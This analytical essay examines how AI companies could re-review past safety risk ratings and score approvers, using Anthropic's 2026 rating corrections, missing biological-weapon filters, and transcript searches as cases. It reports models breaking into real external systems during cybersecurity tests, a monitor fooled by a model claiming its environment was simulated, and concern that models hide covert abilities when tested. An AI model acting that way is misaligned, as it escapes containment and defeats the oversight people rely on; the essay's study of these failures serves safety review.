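# Re-reviewing past AI safety judgments and scoring the people who made them

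## What it means for a low-risk judgment to be wrong

Companies that build the most capable AI systems check each new one for serious dangers before they release it or let their own staff rely on it. They test whether the system could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against the wishes of the people running it. A person or committee, called the approver, then signs off. The dated, recorded judgment about how much risk the system poses is called a risk call. A risk call is a low-risk classification if it puts the system below the level at which the company would have to add stronger safeguards or stop.

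Hospitals and drug regulators have routines for rechecking their own reassuring judgments, including ones that nobody has complained about. An AI company could do the same through scheduled re-review, in which it rechecks past risk judgments on a fixed date or by random draw, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It might also score the people who made them. But it would first need to define a wrong judgment, and defining it as one that was followed by harm does not work.

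### Who signs, and what they sign

Under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, staff experts at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

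The report that the two executives sign is an argument. It gives the risk that remains after safeguards for each threat, then ends with an overall assessment and an explanation of why the benefits justify that risk. The policy already requires a small amount of re-review. If Anthropic starts using a significantly riskier model internally between two reports, it must discuss in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable given what has since come out. An outside party also checks compliance about once a year, but only with the policy's procedures, so a company could pass even if all its ratings were wrong.

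Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without waiting for their recommendation. The board can reverse the decision. Someone scoring OpenAI's approvers could therefore score the group that weighed the evidence or the executive who accepted the risk, and would need a record that keeps their judgments separate.

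OpenAI's low-risk judgment also differs from Anthropic's. The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI). A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. If a model's scores on a set of automated tests stay below preset thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that it has reached neither level and recommend no further action. OpenAI dropped the words "low" and "medium" from the framework in April 2025 because those levels had played no part in its operations, so a low-risk classification there now means that a model has not reached High. This is a claim about what the model can do, so a later test could refute it even if no one had been harmed.

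OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still sorts tests by High and Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team behind these ratings. OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

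*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in December 2025 and found that most don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, while Anthropic scored 75 percent.

### Bad outcomes and quiet years

Suppose an approver rates a release low-risk, meaning a 1 percent chance of serious harm within a year. If harm then occurs, the approver may still have been right, since about one in a hundred such releases should cause serious harm. Over a hundred releases, each with a true risk of 1 percent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A company that treated every harm as proof of a bad judgment would eventually blame an approver whose estimates were all accurate.

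A year without reported harm doesn't show that a low-risk rating was right. A release with a 20 percent chance of causing harm in its first year should never be rated low-risk, but four times out of five it will get through that year without causing any. Harm can also go unnoticed because nobody looked for it.

Both a harm and a year without one still give some evidence about whether a low-risk judgment was right. Suppose the true yearly risk was either 1 percent, which would make the judgment right, or 20 percent, which would make it wrong. A harm is twenty times as likely if the judgment was wrong, while a year without harm is only about 1.24 times as likely if it was right (0.99 divided by 0.80). A harm is therefore strong evidence against a low rating and a harmless year is weak evidence for it, so it takes about fourteen harmless years to offset one harm.

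How much a harm should change anyone's opinion of a low rating depends on the base rate, meaning how often something happens across all comparable cases. Suppose one in twenty of a company's low ratings is wrong. Out of 2,000 low-rated releases, 100 carry the 20 percent risk and produce about 20 harms, while the other 1,900 carry the 1 percent risk and produce about 19. When a harm occurs, a bad call and bad luck are therefore about equally likely explanations. If half of the company's low ratings are wrong, the chance that the harm followed a bad call is about 95 percent.

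Waiting to see whether harm occurs is close to useless for checking judgments about the dangers these policies mainly address. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A year without such an event is only 1.01 times as likely if the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000 as if it was 1 in 100.

### Three tests, and one invented release

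An outcome error is a low-risk classification followed by the harm judged unlikely. A premise error is a risk judgment based on a factual claim that later proved false, whether or not harm followed. A re-rating is a reviewer's new rating, made with later evidence, of the risk as it stood on the original date.

Suppose a company releases a coding assistant on March 1. The approver signs a judgment that the assistant has a 2 percent chance of destroying a customer's data within twelve months. Company rules would require a human to confirm every deletion if the chance were 5 percent or higher, so the assistant ships without that step. The file lists two reasons for the judgment: the assistant never deleted anything without permission in 400 test sessions, and an automatic monitor reads every customer session and can halt it.

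A year passes and no customer loses data, so there is no outcome error. Then an engineer discovers that nobody had connected the monitor to one of the company's two products, and that it had read only about 60 percent of sessions. That is a premise error, even if every unread session was harmless. The company gives reviewers the March file and the engineer's finding and asks them what the risk was on March 1. They answer 6 percent, which is above the threshold for low risk. The judgment therefore fails on its premises and on re-rating, although it passes the outcome test, which is the only one most people would have thought to apply.

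The tests can disagree in other ways if the details change. If the reviewers had answered 4 percent, the premise would still be false, but the classification would stand because the company would have shipped the assistant even if it had known the correct facts. If instead a customer had lost data in June, but the monitor had worked as described and the reviewers still thought 2 percent was about right, the only error would be an outcome error, and as far as anyone could tell, it would be bad luck.

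Reviewers re-rating the March decision must judge the risk as it was in March. If the company gives the assistant access to live databases in August, the added risk belongs to the August decision. An October test of the unchanged March model does count, because it concerns something that was already true in March. The reviewers also need the March definitions. Anyone re-rating an OpenAI "medium" from 2024, for example, would have to use a scale that the company has since abolished. Reviewers who know the outcome will also tend to find it more foreseeable than it was, which is hindsight bias.

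In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1, after more evaluations, the company had concluded that Astra did meet it. The August judgment fails none of the three tests, since it claimed only a possibility and OpenAI had already put its strictest research safeguards around the model. But if an approver had signed "not Critical" in early August, and the model had not changed in between, the September finding would have been a re-rating that contradicted the signed judgment.

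Looking for premise errors is only practical if the approver wrote the premises down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company to documenting why it finds a model's risk acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. A re-reviewer could use such a document as a checklist. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it does this to keep the current assessment valid, and no one has to judge whether the original decision was right.

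### Counting the errors

We can learn little from a single risk judgment, so it makes sense to measure a batch. The false omission rate is the share of low-risk judgments that were wrong, under a stated definition of "wrong". Suppose a company has made fifty risk judgments and reviewers have since re-rated all of them. Here, a low-risk judgment is wrong if the reviewers no longer rate the case as low-risk.

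| Original call | Re-rated above the line | Re-rated below the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| High | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The false omission rate is the share of low ratings that were wrong, which is 4 out of 40, or 10 percent. It helps in deciding how far to trust a low rating. People easily confuse it with the false negative rate, which is the share of dangerous systems that were rated low. That rate divides the same 4 mistakes by the 10 systems that really were above the line, giving 40 percent. A company could truthfully publish either figure and would probably prefer the lower one.

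The false omission rate also depends on the base rate. Ten of the fifty systems were above the line, so an approver who signed everything as low without reading a page would have a false omission rate of 20 percent. The careful approver's 10 percent is a real improvement on that. But at a company where only one system in fifty is above the line, the approver who reads nothing would have a false omission rate of 2 percent, a fifth of the careful approver's. That approver's false negative rate would be 100 percent at both companies. A false omission rate is therefore nearly meaningless as a score for a person unless the base rate is reported with it.

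Whether a low-risk judgment was wrong depends on how much harm counts as an error. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses harm starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while its newer Frontier Governance Framework includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would be the kind of harm the newer framework covers, but it would fall below the older one's threshold. Anyone counting outcome errors has to choose the threshold before looking at the events.

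### Systems that never ran

The table depends on re-ratings for all fifty systems. If the company counts actual harms instead, it can't fill in the row of high ratings. A system that the company blocked never ran, so nobody knows whether it would have caused harm. If a system released with stronger safeguards caused no harm, the safeguards may be the reason.

If four of the forty low-rated systems caused harm and the ten high-rated ones were never deployed, the false omission rate is still 4 out of 40. But the false negative rate depends on how many of the ten blocked systems would have caused harm, which is unknown. It is 4 out of 14, or 29 percent, if all of them would have, and 4 out of 4, or 100 percent, if none would have. The base rate is also uncertain, somewhere between 8 and 28 percent.

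Excess caution therefore never shows up as an error. OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This seems reasonable for dangerous technology, but it removes borderline systems from the group whose outcomes people can see, which tends to lower the false omission rate. It also leaves no record of whether the caution was necessary. Astra is now in that position, because its behavior behind safeguards will not show what it would have done without them.

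Re-rating fills part of the gap, because a company can keep testing a system it never released, but the tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects disaster from superintelligent AI. They objected that testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that the companies failed to allow for dangerous models that pass. They reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework; the 2025 version does treat any single round of testing as a lower bound. Even so, reviewers who rerun the original tests on the original model may well repeat the original miss and wrongly confirm the low-risk judgment.

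### Ratings without numbers

The figures used so far came from an imaginary approver. Real frameworks are much less specific. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored their twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

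These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in private than it promises in public. Some of the documents have also changed since they were scored. But the complaint predates the study and still applies after some of the changes. Collman and colleagues had already found that none of the five frameworks they examined provided for estimating probabilities. They wanted a process that would produce figures, but did not insist that the framework itself contain them. OpenAI states in its newer document that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the document gives no probabilities. Anthropic promises an overall risk assessment in every report but does not promise a figure.

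For scoring, even a rough probability is better than an adjective, because it specifies what the approver meant. "Very low" might mean one in a thousand to one approver and one in twenty to another. If harm follows, both can say that their judgment allowed for it, and nobody can show otherwise. A company might object that any figure would be a guess, and that a guess that looks precise is worse than an honest adjective. Collman and colleagues reply that a guess is fine as long as people can see it, challenge it and update it.

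Without probabilities, reviewers cannot check calibration, which is whether events given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. They can still count outcome errors if the judgment named the harm it was ruling out, but they cannot say how many errors would have been too many. They can change a rating from "low" to "moderate," for example, but cannot tell how big the change is. The lack of probabilities barely affects premise errors, because a claim such as "the monitor read every session" is true or false regardless of the number or adjective recorded with it.

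## Anthropic's correction of its February 2026 risk ratings

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic revised a risk rating it had published in February. It had rated the risk of its models helping someone build a known type of chemical or biological weapon as very low, and it now believes the risk at that time was low rather than very low. As far as the company could tell, nobody had come to harm in between, but it had discovered that the filters meant to block such help had never run for about 50,000 people.

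This was a re-rating because it changed Anthropic's view of the risk as it stood in February. Anthropic also rated two other dangers higher in August than in February, but those ratings apply to newer models and do not revise the February ones. Press accounts did not distinguish between these changes, but anyone scoring the people who made the ratings would have to.

### The ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

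Anthropic began with a pilot report on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The pilot came out on October 28, but Anthropic (2025) explained that it described the risk as it stood in early summer and relied mostly on evidence up to August 20.

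The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated four dangers. The first was sabotage by a misaligned model. The second was AI doing research so fast that it upsets the balance of power between nations or gives a misaligned model the means to cause a catastrophe. The last two were known chemical and biological weapons that a small group might make with a model's help, and novel ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

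| Danger | Pilot, October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low, but not fully negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Not covered | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Not covered | Very low but not negligible | February rating revised to low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not covered | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Below a rewritten threshold |

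In April, between the two full reports, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and amended it three days later. One amendment clarified that testers had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Anyone who had read only the first version could have thought the safeguard had passed a harder test. The correction is small, but risk ratings depend on factual claims of this kind.

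The ratings for novel weapons are hard to compare because Anthropic changed its threshold from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers the August report, notes that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help the relevant people without meeting the new threshold. Such help could well have met the old one. A reviewer who re-rated the February judgment using the new threshold would therefore judge it too leniently.

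In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz accepts the new wording as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that route to a weapon. He also thinks companies should need much stronger reasons than they now do to loosen a threshold, especially when a model is about to cross it.

### The duty to look back

Section 3.3 of Anthropic's scaling policy includes a part headed "Review of past Risk Reports and decisions". It requires each new report to cover noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards changed, or departed from what the last report described, along with "their implications for the overall level of risk". Anthropic must also reconsider internal releases it made between reports and discuss "whether they appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". Finally, it must report changes to its safety roadmap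 (a list of planned improvements) and any goals it missed.

Anthropic's duty under that section begins only when someone notices that a safeguard has changed or failed. The section doesn't require Anthropic to check whether each old rating was right, so a rating based on weak reasoning would never be reviewed if every safeguard worked as described.

The February report was the first under this version of the policy, so the company first had an earlier report to review in August. The failed filters clearly fell under the requirement about safeguards. Anthropic could probably have met that requirement by describing the failure and explaining how it affected current risk. It also chose to correct the old rating, which gives outsiders a correction they can count.

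No outside check would have forced Anthropic to correct the ratings. The yearly third-party review covers only procedure. When the policy calls for experts to review a Risk Report itself, they assess whether it has enough information and sound reasoning, say where they disagree with it, and suggest how the company could reduce the risk. They could volunteer an opinion on last year's ratings, but that isn't part of the review the policy describes.

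### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that read conversations with a model and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not act on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where paid contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

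The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the affected traffic never reached the people and programs that look for misuse. The failure could last so long because even a reviewer who checked the logs every month would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, someone would have had to compare the log with a separate list of all the traffic.

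Anthropic left the vetting of the contractors to outside vendors, and it now reports that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make a model misbehave.

The company then searched the old conversations for misuse, using Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the humans had typed during the eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly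 concerning misuse.

This is decent evidence that the gap did no harm, but it would be stronger if the company had not set most of the red-teaming transcripts aside. By the company's own account, an attacker could have got in through a red-teaming job. Suppose one malicious contractor had produced five of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If staff drew their 30 at random from those 378, they would have missed all five about two times out of three. Even if they had drawn one, they might not have recognized it, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous things.

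The 62 transcripts also don't show how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. To estimate that, people would have to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If misuse was very rare, even a large sample might contain none, but it would still put an upper limit on how common misuse could have been.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, because a company that finds a gap in its safeguards after eleven months should raise its estimate of how many others it hasn't found. This is also a good reason to change a rating even when a search finds no victims.

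The February judgment therefore had a premise error but no known outcome error. Anthropic published its rating while the gap was open, and it now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The drafters left the contractors out altogether, rather than wrongly stating that the filters covered all of them.

Omissions like this are harder to catch than false statements, because a reviewer who checks each written claim will not come across them. In this case, though, one claim could have led a reviewer to the omission. The February report listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections for the company's stronger models. Asking for the names of everyone whose conversations bypassed the classifiers, and for proof that Anthropic had vetted each of them, should have turned up 50,000 contractors. The drafters seem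 to have thought mainly about jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards), which the report discusses at length, and less about where the safeguards were not running at all.

In April an outsider tipped off Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. The company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and reports that nobody took customer data or the models themselves. Mythos Preview's exposure came after the February report, so it counts against the company's spring decisions about that model. But the platforms may well have had the same weakness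 in February, and if so, a re-rating of the February risks should include it.

### Which February rating changed

The Next Web reported that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, after publishing a rating of very low at the time. The outlet did not specify which rating Anthropic had revised, and most other coverage led with misalignment, whose rating had moved between the same two levels. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, identified the revised rating as the one for known chemical and biological weapons.

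The February table supports the blog. The classifier gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had already rated the risk from novel ones as low, so only the rating for known ones could have risen from very low. The February report also listed classifiers as a current safeguard only against known weapons. For novel weapons, it listed only continued monitoring of the models' capabilities.

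The blog also made a mistake, saying that the rating for automated research had stayed at low when in February it had been very low. An attentive reader of a 186-page report could get this wrong because Anthropic used similar words for different things. Its February table rates three of the four dangers as very low, but just below the table the company wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". Anyone who read only that sentence would not know that the later correction had changed anything.

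The correction also did not make an acceptable risk unacceptable. In February Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its work justified going ahead, even with one danger already rated low. A second low rating would be very unlikely to have changed that conclusion. Under the definition used so far, the February judgment still counts as a low-risk classification that survived re-rating, so it does not add to the false omission rate, and a company that tracked only that rate would have no record of the most serious error in the report.

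Nor can anyone tell how big the error was, since neither "very low" nor "low" came with a probability.

### A rating raised for uncertainty

Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating from very low to low, but for a different reason. It cited recent disclosures that some models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

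Those arguments take up a large part of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which makes eight main claims about misalignment. The company divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying these three gives the risk from that part, and adding the parts gives the total. Anthropic mostly uses words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely" rather than numbers, so nobody can calculate the total exactly.

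Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning toward a harmful goal without revealing it in their written reasoning, or disguising harmful actions as ordinary ones. Mowshowitz observes that the evidence for this claim comes largely from tests, and that a model with these abilities might recognize a test and hide them. Anthropic concedes that it could be underestimating these abilities, and that if it is, many of its other claims would fail.

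An argument like this can support a very low rating while the actual risk is higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the argument has a 90 percent chance of being sound, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is sound and 1 in 50 if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 3 in 1,000, three times what the argument alone implies. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Strange behavior in a cybersecurity test can therefore raise the rating even if it refutes no particular claim, because it makes the whole argument less likely to hold.

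The Next Web described the change as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence. I don't think the distinction is that clear, since the disclosures were evidence about how far to trust the argument.

 

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and would have given it even if he had accepted nearly all of Anthropic's claims. He also points out that Anthropic rates one part of the total, the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers into a model, as "low." The total can't be lower than one of its parts, so it can't be "very low." On that reading, Anthropic's arguments never supported the lower rating, and the increase it attributed to caution was needed to make the total consistent with its parts.

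The February rating for sabotage still stands as published. The August rating can't show that it was wrong, because the August rating covers more capable models, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, and includes a margin for doubt that the February rating may have lacked. There is some reason to reassess the February rating separately, because Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January break-in that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the center of the February report.

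### The review that Claude wrote

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the misalignment section before publication. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, began by disclosing the conflict of interest in a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models. It described the section as candid and largely faithful.

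According to The Next Web, the review criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". That part relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but the mechanism had failed repeatedly. Some of Anthropic's tests had also leaked into the training data, and a model that has seen a test in training may do well on it without being any safer. The review also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

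Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the review alongside the report. It wrote that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. So when the approvers signed, they had a written warning about a weak premise for at least one safeguard. They can't claim that nobody could have known about the weakness if the premise later turns out to have mattered.

The review also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The published rating is a single word that doesn't show this disagreement, so those who argued for "very low" and those who argued for "low" end up with the same record. If each of them had recorded a probability before the discussion, the company could later compare their accuracy.

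A 24-minute review by a model from the same company can't replace an independent one, because a flaw that makes Claude models misleading might also affect the reviewer. But the review is quick enough to repeat for every past report, and a person can easily check its specific claims, such as the one about the failed mechanism.

### METR's reviews

The most substantial outside checks have come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one of the version dated February 11 and one of a revised version it received on March 3. Publishing both was useful because anyone scoring the approvers needs the text they first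 signed. A version improved by the reviewer's comments would make their judgment look better than it was.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support its rating. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because it had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and poorly framed questions. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In summarizing the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

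Anthropic had argued that its model was far from automating research completely. METR also objected, more broadly, that AI could speed up research a great deal before reaching that point, which could be dangerous too.

METR would probably have disagreed with the very low rating if it had had only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what it had learned since Opus 4.6 was released. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The lack of reports is better evidence here than a year without a catastrophe would be, because many people were using the model for technical work and some of them would probably have noticed if it could take over a whole field of research.

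None of the three tests for a wrong judgment detects the main fault in this case, which is that the approvers had too little evidence for a conclusion that turned out to be right. There was no harm, the re-rating confirmed the original, and the miscounted answer was a trivial premise error. A company that scored only results would give full marks to someone who had guessed well. It would need a separate grade for whether the evidence available at the time justified the rating, ideally from a reviewer who didn't yet know whether the rating had proved right.

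Anthropic responded by planning changes to the public report. METR published an updated review that anticipated those changes, but advised readers to rely on the original review, which assessed the report as first written.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August edition. METR published their review on October 20, and they described it as relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept all its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the outcome in a heading that said METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

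Anthropic did not use its veto, but the veto still matters because when a company can block unfavorable reviews, the published ones will tend to look better than the full set. A count of how often reviewers agreed with the company will then be too high. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many reviews the company commissioned and how many it blocked. Anthropic's policy sets stricter terms for a formal external review, in which reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish their concerns. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand such a review but had not done so for the August report.

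METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both could be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Whether the August judgment was wrong would depend on whether someone scored its risk rating or its position on the threshold.

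METR based this on an unredacted report and extensive private data, which outsiders mostly can't examine. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and list important evidence that it could not discuss. It cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain how to put it together.

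## Searching old test transcripts for missed incidents

Anthropic revised its February rating because it came across a failure in its filters. Its old test records also contained evidence relevant to past ratings. Anthropic generally keeps a transcript of what a model writes and does during a test, and in the summer of 2026 it went back through a very large number of these transcripts. It learned that its models had broken into outside organizations' real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Within seven weeks, the number of known break-ins rose from zero to three, and then to four.

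### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs, four of which hit the same organization. When Anthropic published its findings on July 30, it had made contact with two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

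Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI system chooses its own steps as it searches. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while collecting material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

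The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity and from its model training environments. A first pass checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

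### The chance of finding an incident

The first search found three of the four incidents now known, which suggests a detection probability of 75 percent. With only four cases, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. The 75 percent estimate is also probably too high, because it leaves out any incidents that every search missed.

A search finds an incident only if it includes the right transcript and the reader recognizes the incident in it. If a search covers 80 percent of the relevant transcripts and the reader recognizes 90 percent of the incidents in them, it will find 72 percent overall. Anthropic's first search seems to have failed because it left out relevant transcripts. A complete list of the tests with internet access would have helped with those transcripts, but a more perceptive AI reader would not have. The same kind of list would have revealed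 the missing filters on the contractor platforms.

Incidents that span several runs are easier to find. If a search has a 50 percent chance of recognizing each run independently, it will catch a four-run incident 94 percent of the time and a single-run incident half the time. Three of the four known incidents had a single run each.

Before the summer, Anthropic was even less likely to catch them. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can find common faults but will often miss rare ones. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search contained a break-in. A random sample of 10,000 would have had only a little over a one-in-three chance of including any of the six, and the reviewer would still have had to recognize the break-in.

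The wide search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew about these four before it ran the search. A harder test would be to plant staged incidents among the transcripts, without describing them to the people who design the search, and count how many the search finds.

If people read a random sample of 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first pass set aside and found no incidents, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the set-aside transcripts contained one. Even then, as many as about 470,000 could contain incidents.

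### Estimating what both searches missed

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals there are when they can't see them all. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and check how many have marks. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for incidents. Suppose team A searches a company's transcripts and finds 12 incidents, team B searches separately and finds 10, and six appear on both lists. Team A found six of team B's ten, so its detection probability is about 60 percent. If 12 incidents are 60 percent of the total, the total is 20. In general,

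total ≈ (number found by A × number found by B) ÷ number found by both.

The two teams found 16 different incidents between them, so about four remain that both missed.

Applied to Anthropic's first and last searches, the formula gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3, or four incidents, with none left to find. This is very weak evidence that no incidents remain. Four incidents would be too few for a useful estimate even if the searches were independent, and they were not. The same company ran both, with AI systems doing much of the reading, and it knew what the first search had missed when it ran the last one.

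The formula also assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 20 incidents, and any search has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the ten obvious ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the ten obscure ones. Two searches will each find about ten incidents, and about eight will appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 12. Together the searches will have found nearly 12, so the company will conclude that it has almost everything when it has missed about eight.

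There is some evidence that AI reviewers share a weakness of this kind. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that as true. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, the rate rose to about 50 percent. The wide search did catch this incident, but two searches that rely on Claude to read another Claude model's reasoning could easily miss the same things.

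A better second search would use different evidence, such as network logs, which record where a machine connected regardless of what the model wrote about it. METR might also run a second search, since its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. But METR already knows about the four incidents, so its search would not be independent as the formula requires.

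### The October disclosure

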